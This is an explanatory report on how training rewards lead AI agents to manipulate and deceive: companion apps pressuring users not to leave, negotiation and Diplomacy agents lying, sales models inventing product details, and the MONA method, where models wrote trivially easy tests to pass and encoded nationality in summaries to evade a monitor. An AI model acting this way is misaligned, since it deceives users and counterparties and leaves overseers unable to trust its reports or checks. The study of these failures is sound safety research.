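The second experiment tested whether the tactic depends on rapport. A nationally representative sample of 1,160 American adults chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes, then received the neutral farewell or the promise of one more thing. The promise was as effective at keeping people talking after 5 minutes as after 15. An agent therefore doesn't need to win the user's trust before using this tactic. Even an agent that looked only one step ahead and scored a point whenever the user answered would benefit from it.

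The participants were paid volunteers who had just started talking to Jessie, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The experiments didn't test long-term daily users of a companion, who might find it harder to leave or might have learned to ignore its pleas.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the first experiment, participants reported how much anger, curiosity, guilt and wish to enjoy more of the chat they had felt when they read the reply. The researchers then estimated how much of the extra engagement was due to each feeling.

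After all five tactics, angrier people tended to send more messages and write more words, but not to stay longer. Curiosity helped explain the increases in messages, words and time after the promise of one more thing. It worked in the opposite direction after the "I exist solely for you" reply, perhaps because the neediness put people off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increases, although several of the replies sound designed to cause guilt. The researchers had expected guilt to matter little between strangers, and it could matter more in a long relationship.

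In the second experiment, the promise raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left expected enjoyment at about 57. But the added curiosity accounted for only an estimated 6 or 7 extra seconds and about a quarter of a message, compared with the 82 seconds and 3.4 messages that the same tactic added in the first experiment. Most of the effect must have come from something the curiosity questions didn't measure. Participants also reported their feelings after the conversation, so their behavior may have affected what they remembered.

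Politeness could account for some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 43% answered politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% reacted negatively, while 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. One participant, after the companion grabbed them, offered to come back after 8 p.m. Another asked, "Are you threatening me?" A score based on message counts would count both answers as equally good.

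De Freitas also reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they believe the companion is trying to manipulate them. Recognizing the tactic therefore offers some protection, though a promise of one more thing is harder to recognize as pressure than a message in which the companion grabs the user's arm.

None of the experiments asked participants to rate the session, so they can't show that these tactics raise ratings. The results give some reason to doubt that they do, since people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, and some were angry. An agent scored on satisfaction might learn to avoid the needier replies. The only argument that emotional pressure raises ratings is that agents have an incentive to raise them, while there is much better evidence that flattery and agreement do so.

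### Users the app may lose later

The third experiment measured how the tactics might harm a company. A nationally representative sample of 1,137 American adults read a short exchange from a fictional app called Companiona. The user said goodbye, and the companion gave either one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one. Participants then answered questions on scales up to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Would stop using the app | Would criticize it to others | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
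|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |

Restraint and emotional neglect did significantly worse than the neutral reply on every question. Pressure to respond made people more likely to leave or complain, and premature exit raised only the liability score. The promise of one more thing didn't significantly change any answer. The researchers didn't measure trust directly, but participants judged all five tactics more manipulative than the neutral reply, and that judgment was the most consistent predictor of their other answers.

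An agent scored on each session separately ignores losses in later sessions. Suppose a user normally sends 30 messages per session, and the emotional-neglect reply adds 0.7 messages to the current session, as it did in the first experiment. Suppose the reply also drives away 5 in every 100 users before their next session, an average loss of 1.5 messages per user. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that also counts the next session would lose 1.35 messages to gain 0.7, so it says a plain goodnight. The agent that counts only the current session sees the 0.7 gain and begs the user to stay. Under these assumptions, the agent that counts both sessions avoids the tactic if it drives away more than about 2.6% of users.

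The most effective tactic doesn't fit this pattern. Promising one more thing gained 3.4 messages, so it would be a net loss only if it drove away more than 12% of users before the next session. The third experiment found no sign that it drives anyone away. An agent that valued years of future sessions would have reason to avoid pressure that people resent, but it might use barely noticeable pressure like this as readily as a myopic agent would.

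These were the intentions of people reading about an imaginary app, not records of customers leaving. Someone attached to a companion may say she would quit and then stay. A company could run a better test by comparing how many users actually return after each type of farewell.

### Where the apps' behavior came from

The audit and experiments together show that popular apps used emotional pressure and that it can keep people talking. The audit recorded only what the apps wrote, so it can't show whether they learned this from session scores. The researchers leave open whether the behavior came from optimization, developers' instructions or some side effect of training.

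Several explanations that don't involve session scores are also plausible. A developer may have told the chatbot to sound attached to its user, or scripted the farewells. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover will object to a goodbye as part of the role. The models also learned from human writing, which contains many clingy partners and dramatic exits. The reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm reads like a line from written role-play.

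Flourish showed none of these tactics, perhaps because its developers wrote different instructions, chose a different model or trained it for something other than engagement. Its result shows that a companion app can work without such tactics.

It is also plausible that companion apps learn this behavior from scores. Some optimize for signals from their users, and in the simulated therapy and booking services, training on such signals produced manipulation nobody asked for. But those simulations used ratings, not session length, and in the goodbye experiments, researchers chose the companion's farewells. To show that rewarding longer sessions causes the behavior, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with that reward and one without, and compare how they answer a goodbye. Companies' training records could also settle the question for particular apps.

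### Rules on companion chatbots

Regulators can prohibit this behavior without knowing where it came from. China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which five government bodies issued in April 2026, took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate a person's personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, and exempt ordinary customer service and work tools. As Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) explains, Article 8 bars providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that cause emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. It also bars emotional manipulation that pushes users into decisions against their own interests.

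The measures also require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to warn those who seem overdependent. Article 19 requires a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

The wording is broad, and the largest companies responded by removing features. ByteDance shut down the personas that users had built in Doubao, and Alibaba did the same in Qwen. Some were modeled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Just Security notes that the required safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, which may show up only in data such as usage time.

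American states have written narrower rules. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House text of the state's new law, requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent certain techniques when they know a user is under 18 or aim the chatbot at minors. These include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete their account. They also include discouraging breaks, using excessive praise to prolong use, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, a summary of the enacted version by the law firm Hunton, describes the same duty to prevent manipulative engagement.

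Oregon has passed a similar law, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that California's earlier law has no comparable ban. The California law requires break reminders every three hours for known minors and disclosures that the chatbot is artificial.

Washington's list covers the "I exist solely for you" reply, which simulates distress at being left. The promise of one more thing worked best in the experiments, but the list describes that tactic least clearly. The reply expresses no distress and doesn't openly discourage a break, though a court might still find that it prolongs an emotional relationship.

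The protection also does not cover adults, the only people tested in the experiments. Legislators had good reasons to start with minors, who may be more vulnerable. China's ban on inducing dependence covers all ages, while the United States has no equivalent law for adults.

Washington's list regulates what a chatbot may say but not how its developer scores it, so a company could filter out every listed phrase and still train its model to lengthen sessions. Training would then favor whichever unlisted replies keep people longest, much as the simulated booking assistant began discouraging bookings once a veto stopped it from inventing them. To remove the incentive, a regulator would have to check what the score measures and whether it drops when a user says goodnight and leaves.

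## Lying to the other side in negotiations, games and sales

Flattery, hidden errors and emotional pressure all influence the person whose behavior sets the agent's score. In a negotiation, an agent can also gain by lying to someone who has no say in its score. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to bargain with suppliers and scores it on the deals it gets. If the agent gets a deal by lying to a supplier (the counterparty), the company may be quite happy with that deal.

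An agent and a counterparty must divide two books, one hat and three balls. Neither can see how much the other values each item.

| | Each book | Hat | Each ball | All six items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Counterparty | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If the agent admits that it has no use for the books, the counterparty knows that leaving them to her is no concession, so she asks for a ball as well. The agent gets the hat and two balls, worth 8, and she gets the books and a ball, worth 7.

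Now suppose the agent claims to value each book at 2, the hat at 3 and each ball at 1. It asks for the books, then lets her persuade it to give them up in return for the hat and all three balls. By its claimed values, this looks like an even split of 6 points each, but the agent actually gets 10 and she gets 6. Scoring the agent on both sides' combined points wouldn't discourage the lie, because the total rises from 15 to 16.

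In the loan example, the customer gave the invented source a 9 because she misjudged it. Here the evaluator's score is correct, since the deal is worth 10 to the company. A full transcript of the negotiation would change the score only if the company cared about misleading the supplier. Whether the lie counts as reward hacking therefore depends on whether the developers would object to it.

The trick needs at least two messages, because asking for the books gains nothing until the agent gives them up. An agent scored on each message separately would have no reason to use it, unless the evaluator rated the first message by how useful it expected that message to be later. But the value of a deal is unknown until the two sides agree, so developers often score the whole dialogue at once. The agent is then myopic over a whole dialogue, which is long enough to set up the trick and benefit from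 it.

### Reputation beyond a single deal

Repeated dealings give people a reason to be honest that a single deal doesn't. Suppose the agent and the counterparty will bargain ten more times, and she has an even chance of discovering the lie. If she does, she will distrust the agent and bargain harder, so each later deal will be worth 7 points to the agent instead of 8. The lie gains 2 points now but loses an average of 5 later (0.5 × 10 × 1). An agent that counts all eleven deals equally therefore tells the truth, while one scored on each dialogue separately lies, just as the bank's assistant ignored any exposure that came after its rating.

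A company's agent may also talk to thousands of strangers once each, so its lies mostly damage the company's reputation. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* includes this damage in an economic model of a sales chatbot. Each dollar by which the chatbot exaggerates a product's value raises the customer's estimate by α dollars, where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more she relies on the chatbot instead of other sources. Exaggeration also has an expected cost to the company, so the company gains from exaggerating until one more dollar of exaggeration would raise that expected cost by α dollars.

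Suppose the 100th dollar of exaggeration costs the company 10 cents, the 200th costs 20 cents, and so on. The most profitable exaggeration is then $800 if α is 0.8 and $200 if α is 0.2. The chatbot has a reason to stop there only if its objective includes this cost. If developers score it on the sale alone, it has a reason to keep exaggerating as long as customers believe any of the exaggeration.

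Customers who know how much exaggeration to expect can allow for it, so nobody is fooled. But this puts honest sellers at a disadvantage. In one of the paper's examples, a car dealer truthfully says he can't go below $32,000. The customer assumes he is bluffing, offers $26,000 and leaves disappointed.

The paper argues that a false claim about one's lowest price is acceptable where both sides expect such claims, but that a car dealer's false claim that a mechanic recently certified the airbags is wrong, because the dealer invites the customer to trust it. Customs differ between countries. People may also trust a chatbot on subjects where they would doubt a human dealer, so a bluff that fools nobody when a dealer makes it could deceive people when a chatbot does.

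### When to believe the other side

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify or enforce. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still convey information, but less of it the more the two sides' interests differ.

Suppose an adviser knows how much a client should invest in a fund, and any amount from $0 to $10,000 is equally likely to be right. His commission makes him want her to invest $1,000 more than that. She can't trust an exact figure from him, because if the right amount were $2,000, he would say $3,000. But she can trust him if he says only whether the right amount is below or above $3,000. She then invests the midpoint of that range, which is $1,500 or $6,500. If the right amount is $2,000, he wants her to invest $3,000, which is closer to $1,500 than to $6,500, so he truthfully says "below".

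If he wanted her to invest over $2,500 more than the right amount, even this would stop working, and she would do best to ignore him. A seller who only wants the highest price is in that position. He would praise the product whatever it was worth, so a careful buyer learns nothing from his praise.

Dividing several items leaves more room for honest talk, because both sides can gain by learning who wants what. Pretending to want an item works less well the more agents do it. Suppose one of the items is a set of books, and half of all agents really want it and say so. If one in ten of the others pretends to want it, the claim is true 91% of the time. If all of the others pretend, it is true half the time, so the counterparty learns nothing from it.

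Lying works best against people who expect honesty. Many experiments train or test agents with simulated partners that don't become more suspicious as the agents lie more, so the results may overstate how well lying would work in a market where people learn from being lied to.

Actions in a game can mislead even opponents who expect tricks. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed human players into folding, and how AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, sent troops to places it had no plan to attack. Unlike cheap talk, a poker bluff costs money if someone calls it. Opponents can't ignore a large bet, because it sometimes does mean a strong hand.

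### Feigned interest in worthless items

The first clear case of a language agent misleading a counterparty came from Facebook's AI researchers. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 text negotiations between people who had to divide books, hats and balls. The items were worth a total of 10 points to each person, and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

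The researchers built their agents in three stages:

1. A neural network learned to imitate the human negotiators. It wrote fluent English but compromised too easily.
2. A copy of this imitator practiced in about 4,000 simulated negotiations against another copy that never changed. Its reward depended on the points it won by the end. After every four of these updates, it had another round of imitation to keep its language close to human English.
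3. Some agents also planned ahead. Before each turn, they drafted ten messages, simulated five possible continuations of each, and sent the message with the best average result.

The table gives the agent's average score first and its partner's second, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Against the imitator | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
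| Trained on points | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Trained on points and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent that was trained on points and also planned ahead beat its human partners on average, but scored no higher against people than the imitator did. It earned more than the imitator when it reached a deal, but 43% of its negotiations ended without one. It often kept rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, many of whom preferred to get nothing rather than give in. Their refusals lowered the agent's score within the episode, but people can punish only behavior they notice, and feigned interest is much harder to notice than stubbornness.

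Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of agents that feigned interest in a worthless item and later conceded it as a compromise. In their example, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and the other items, four books and a ball, at nothing. It offered its partner the ball in exchange for everything else. When the partner refused, the agent said it needed the hats and the partner could have the rest. The partner accepted, so the agent got all 10 points available to it and the partner got 6.

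The agents also tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way often ended the negotiation. The researchers suspect that the agents therefore used these words to get their offers accepted.

### Where the feigned interest came from

Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Nobody wrote a rule for feigning interest or rewarded it directly, but the agents had first imitated thousands of human bargainers, some of whom may have feigned interest too.

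The researchers describe those people as generally honest, which suggests that imitation alone would rarely produce a deceptive message. But training on points can reinforce even one that appears only occasionally, so the agents could have learned the tactic from the examples and then used it more often because it was rewarded. Testing this would require counts of how often the people, the imitator and the trained agents each feigned interest, which the researchers do not give.

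The example also has a simpler explanation. Asking for everything except the ball is an ordinary greedy opening, and an agent that always asks for too much will sometimes ask for things it doesn't value. Giving those things up can still mislead the partner about what the agent wants. If that gets the agent a better deal, it counts as deception even if the agent didn't plan it.

An agent could also find the trick without any training on points. The agent that combined imitation with planning chose the message with the best simulated result, so it could pick a deceptive message that imitation alone would rarely produce. The deception would then come from the agent's search for a good deal during the negotiation.

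*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* points out that AI systems can learn to deceive by trial and error, without an explicit model of their opponent, and that such systems are sometimes easily deceived themselves. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, call deceit a complex skill that requires guessing what the other side believes.

The 2017 experiment is best read as evidence that a reward for points can favor deceptive bargaining even if nobody asks for it. It doesn't show how much of the deception came from the reward.

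### CICERO's promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate alliances in private and then submit their moves, and no rule makes them keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes CICERO, a program from Meta that combines a language model with strategic planning. According to Meta AI, CICERO played 40 games against 82 anonymous people, scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

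Meta presented honesty as one of CICERO's strengths. Its developers trained it on a "truthful" subset of human games and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. But as The Decoder explains, CICERO recalculated its intended moves whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. It could therefore make a promise that matched its plans and break it a few minutes later.

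Meta's researchers said on Reddit, posting as MetaAI_Official, that CICERO might change its mind but didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. They also said that the best human players rarely lie, because lying destroys trust. A Diplomacy game lasts many turns, so a player's reputation can affect its result, unlike in a one-off sale.

Park and colleagues examined the transcripts and disputed the claim that CICERO was honest. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise, so a change of mind can't explain this case. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first.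 After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These cases show that the honesty measures failed at least sometimes. Matching messages to planned moves does not prevent a lie about a phone call. The Decoder also reports that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, so some false promises may have been errors instead of strategy, though they could still mislead the other player.

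Selected transcripts can't show how common such behavior was. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO, knowing that there was a bot in the game. CICERO won 20 of them. The researchers used software to compare players' promises with their later moves:

| Messages | Flagged as broken promises |
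|---|---|
| From CICERO to people | 0.76% |
| From people to CICERO | 1.2% |
| From people to other people | 1.5% |

CICERO thus seems to have broken fewer promises than the people did and still won most of the games. However, the people took 14.4% of its messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of each other's. They also reported lying more often to CICERO than to other people.

Only about half of the messages the software flagged were broken promises. It also missed false alliances and long plans that couldn't be reduced to a specific move, so it could have overlooked deception like the North Sea plot. Still, the study gives a better idea of how often CICERO broke simple promises than a few striking transcripts do.

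CICERO is weak evidence that training an agent to win teaches it to lie in words, because its language model learned from human games, while reinforcement learning shaped its planning. It also seems to win more through tactics than through communication. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had versions of CICERO play each other, the best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centers, the territories that decide the game, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. These games give little reason to think that deception contributed much to CICERO's wins, though Park and colleagues suggest that it helped.

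Another way to prevent broken promises is to make them enforceable. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* lets Diplomacy agents negotiate joint plans as binding contracts. An agent can't profit by breaking such a contract, but it could still gain by misleading the other side about anything the contract doesn't cover.

### Lies from prompts and lies from training

Many language models will deceive a counterparty if instructed to, which shows that they can deceive but is little evidence of what they learn when their reward depends on the deal. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tested the effects of instructions and training separately. Their models played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and a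 bargainer in the task from *Deal or No Deal?* Another model played a trusting listener.

The main measure, belief misalignment, is based on how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before. Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer starts out 50% sure that it has one. If the seller's hints raise this to 90%, her belief has moved 0.4 further from the truth. The measure adds up such changes over all the facts that matter to her and divides the total by the number of messages from the seller. It therefore reflects misleading hints as well as false statements. On 60 dialogues rated by people, it matched their judgments of deception better than four other measures did.

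The researchers rescaled the results from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the speaker misled the listener more. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the statements were lies.

Instructions had large and sometimes unexpected effects. In the bargaining task, telling GPT-4o mini or the larger Llama 3.1 assistant to deceive raised its score by over 0.6. Telling models to focus on getting a good result markedly reduced deception in that task, but could increase it where the goal was less clear. In house selling, Google's Gemma 2 scored lower when told to be truthful or cooperative (0.33, against 0.48 by default), but the larger Llama assistant scored higher (0.75, against 0.67), so a company can't rely on such an instruction to keep its sales agent honest.

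The general training that turns a base model into an assistant also had mixed effects. It raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in house selling, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in nutrition advice. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that assistants are often more deceptive than base models in strategic tasks, but their Llama results don't support this in the bargaining task, where the smaller model's score fell from 0.33 to 0.16 and the larger one's stayed at 0.31.

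They then used several methods to train the smaller Llama model on whole house-selling conversations. Task reward in the table measures success at the seller's task.

| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard assistant | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for task reward and less deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained for less deception, best method | 0.40 | 0.11 |
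| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Training for task reward alone didn't make the model a more successful seller and barely changed how much it misled buyers, so this experiment doesn't show that rewarding sales causes lying. Training can greatly reduce lying, however, since the best method produced a deception score 78% below the standard assistant's.

The most honest version earned about a quarter less task reward than the standard assistant, but so did the version trained only for task reward. Some of the loss may therefore come from the training methods rather than from honesty. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues kept the base model's task reward and cut its belief misalignment from 0.42 to 0.25, so the seller could become at least somewhat more honest without losing task reward.

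The buyers were models that readily believed what they were told, and the task was only to get them to view the house. A real buyer who came to see a garage that didn't exist would probably leave annoyed, but a score based only on whether the buyer agrees to a viewing wouldn't reflect that.

### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In a sale, the customer's decision to buy can determine the agent's score even if nobody asks her to rate the agent. She usually decides before she can check what the agent told her about the product, and the seller may be satisfied as long as she buys.

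In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what models learn from decisions of this kind. They trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two messages from the same product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the message they preferred.

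In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience had chosen and the reasoning it had written before that message. In the other method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. Each message was a complete episode, so these models were myopic, with a horizon of one reply.

El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages against the source material for false claims and other faults. The table shows the share of messages with each fault before training and after training that included the audience's comments.

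| Fault | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statement uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Post contains disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Post encourages harmful behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

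The models had instructions to remain truthful, so prompts to lie can't explain the increases. In one example, the product description for a watch case didn't list its material. The untrained model left the material out, while the trained one advertised "soft and flexible silicone". In another example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post.

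El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen's posts. The rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell by 29% in the same test. Some of the smaller increases are hard to tell from chance, because 0.9% of the 1,024 test products is only about nine pitches.

False claims also can't explain most of the trained models' success in sales. Llama's pitches won about 56% of comparisons against the untrained version's, 6 points more than an even split, but the share that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional misrepresentation had turned a certain loss into a win, together they would account for only 0.3 of the 6 points. Lying could have helped Qwen's social media posts more, since they gained 7.5 points with 3 more false posts per hundred. In the sales test,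 as in the political persuasion experiments, the false claims may have been mostly a by-product.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar traits instead of personal biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Campaign disinformation did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

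Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But they didn't buy anything, so they couldn't find out that a watch case wasn't silicone, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou note that real users can also draw on outside knowledge to catch and penalize invented details, which might reduce the problem.

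El and Zou argue that companies have much stronger incentives to win customers than to prevent such harm, because it usually falls on the public. When they tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job because the material concerned elections. They found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media engagement.

American law prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou think the silicone claim could be illegal. A fine for the company doesn't automatically lower the agent's score, so developers would have to build a penalty into training, for instance by subtracting points for claims that the product description doesn't support. El and Zou suggest using automated checks like theirs during training, though they warn that a fixed set can't catch every kind of misleading message.

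## What a far-sighted evaluator prevents and what it leaves

A buyer who believes a false sales pitch usually discovers the truth after the agent has received its score. One remedy is for the evaluator to mark down actions that seem likely to end badly. The training method MONA relies on these ratings for foresight, because the agent itself looks only one step ahead.

### How MONA works

The agent's score for each step has two parts. The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, covers what the action has achieved so far. The approval, rᴬ, is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. As Farquhar and colleagues define it, a MONA agent takes the action with the highest sum:

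π(s) = argmaxₐ [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)]

Here, s is the current situation, a is a possible action, and π(s) is the action the agent takes. The formula contains no later rewards, so the agent gains from preparing for one only if the evaluator predicts the benefit and likes it.

A far-sighted evaluator's approval lets a myopic agent learn useful preparation, such as asking a clarifying question. When a bank customer asked about "the fee", asking which one she meant scored 4 and guessing scored 7, so a purely myopic assistant guessed. An evaluator who expects the clarifying question to help might add 5 points for asking and 1 for guessing. Asking would then score 9 and guessing 8, so the assistant would ask.

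The evaluator can research an action for as long as she likes, but she must not wait to see what it leads to. If she did, the agent could again increase its reward by arranging the results. Developers don't need a special algorithm for MONA. They can split each episode into one-step episodes, add the evaluator's approval to each step's reward, and run ordinary reinforcement learning on them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

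### Writing tests and then passing them

In the coding experiment, Gemini learned through ordinary training to write correct but far too easy tests for its own programs. A second copy of Gemini was told to grade the tests only for validity and correctness, and this grade counted a tenth as much as the program's results.

Suppose thorough tests get a grade of 0.9 and easy ones 0.8, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. If the grade has a weight of 0.1, ordinary training gives a total reward of 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for easy ones, so it favors easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the weighted grade, which is 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for easy ones, so it favors thorough tests.

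In ten runs of each method, the MONA models scored lower on the tests they had written themselves, but higher on thorough tests the researchers held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was already too good at such problems to improve much. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MONA would improve a model already trying its best.

MONA's success here probably also depended on the grader. Lindner told Filan that it probably slightly favored fuller tests, despite its instructions. If it had judged only correctness, easy and thorough tests would have scored the same, and nothing in MONA would have favored the thorough ones. Lindner expected that the model would still keep its initial habit of writing reasonable tests, but Filan pointed out that trivial tests are also the shortest to write.

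### Hiding nationality in a summary

The second experiment tested whether a model would learn to deceive a monitor. Gemini read an invented loan application and summarized the relevant factors, then accepted or rejected the application using only its own summary. The developers didn't want nationality to affect the decision, so another copy of Gemini penalized any mention or hint of it in the summary.

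The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. The best possible average without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4 while receiving almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities across the applications greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

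The MONA model scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference. A slanted summary increases reward only through the decision that follows, so MONA never rewarded the slant, even though the monitor couldn't detect it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against including a monitor's penalty in the reward when training over a full episode, unless developers can tolerate hidden reasoning. Such training can teach a model to evade the monitor instead of behaving well.

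This is good evidence that MONA can prevent a deception the evaluator doesn't notice. But the deception needed two steps, and the researchers built the task so that it would be rewarded.

### Blocking the camera, with good and bad forecasts

The third experiment used a simulated grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera monitored the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The developers wanted only one box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

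The researchers set the approval by calculating how well an agent that behaved as intended could do from each position. With this perfect forecast, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera.

Adding larger random errors to the forecast made the one-step agent less reliable, and it sometimes failed to finish the task. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance, and even with large errors there was a planning horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera. With no approval, the one-step agent avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval, but it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

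These errors were random, and the agent couldn't influence them. The test therefore shows that MONA can work with a careless evaluator, but not how well it works when the agent is actively misleading the evaluator.

Heath, an independent researcher, revisited the same grid in a 2026 preprint. In the data the original team had released from its neural-network runs, ordinary training ended with the agent using the camera hack in 91.5% of episodes. MONA's agent never used it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm what the original data contain, but they don't come from a full rerun of the experiment.

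Heath's experiments replaced the perfect forecast with a learned one. One model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behavior, another predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the developers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. We therefore can't tell from the pilot whether learned approval is safe or the agent was undertrained.

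### When approval depends on results

The most informative failure came when Farquhar and colleagues changed how summaries were scored in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a separate decision-maker that training never updated, and scored the summary by whether the resulting decision was correct, rather than by a model's judgment of it. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the decision-maker would pick up on nationality. The hack returned because a single action could now be rewarded for its consequences.

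Forecasts can make approval depend on results again, though less directly. Suppose the evaluator uses a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, to forecast how well a summary will score. Some traders may notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score without saying why. The evaluator sees a favorable forecast and approves of the summary, which rewards the deception.

Filan concluded from cases like this that the danger comes from an evaluator who foresees a plan's high score but not the bad method behind it. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the plan, and one who sees the method will reject it. Lindner thought that a person who thinks a plan through would rarely foresee the score and miss the method, but agreed that this could happen with a prediction market.

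The safest forecasts are therefore also the most limited. An evaluator can ask whether an action would help her finish the task herself, which rules out actions she couldn't follow up on. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, since people can judge many plans they couldn't have made. At the other extreme, she can reward actual results, and if she does this fully, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

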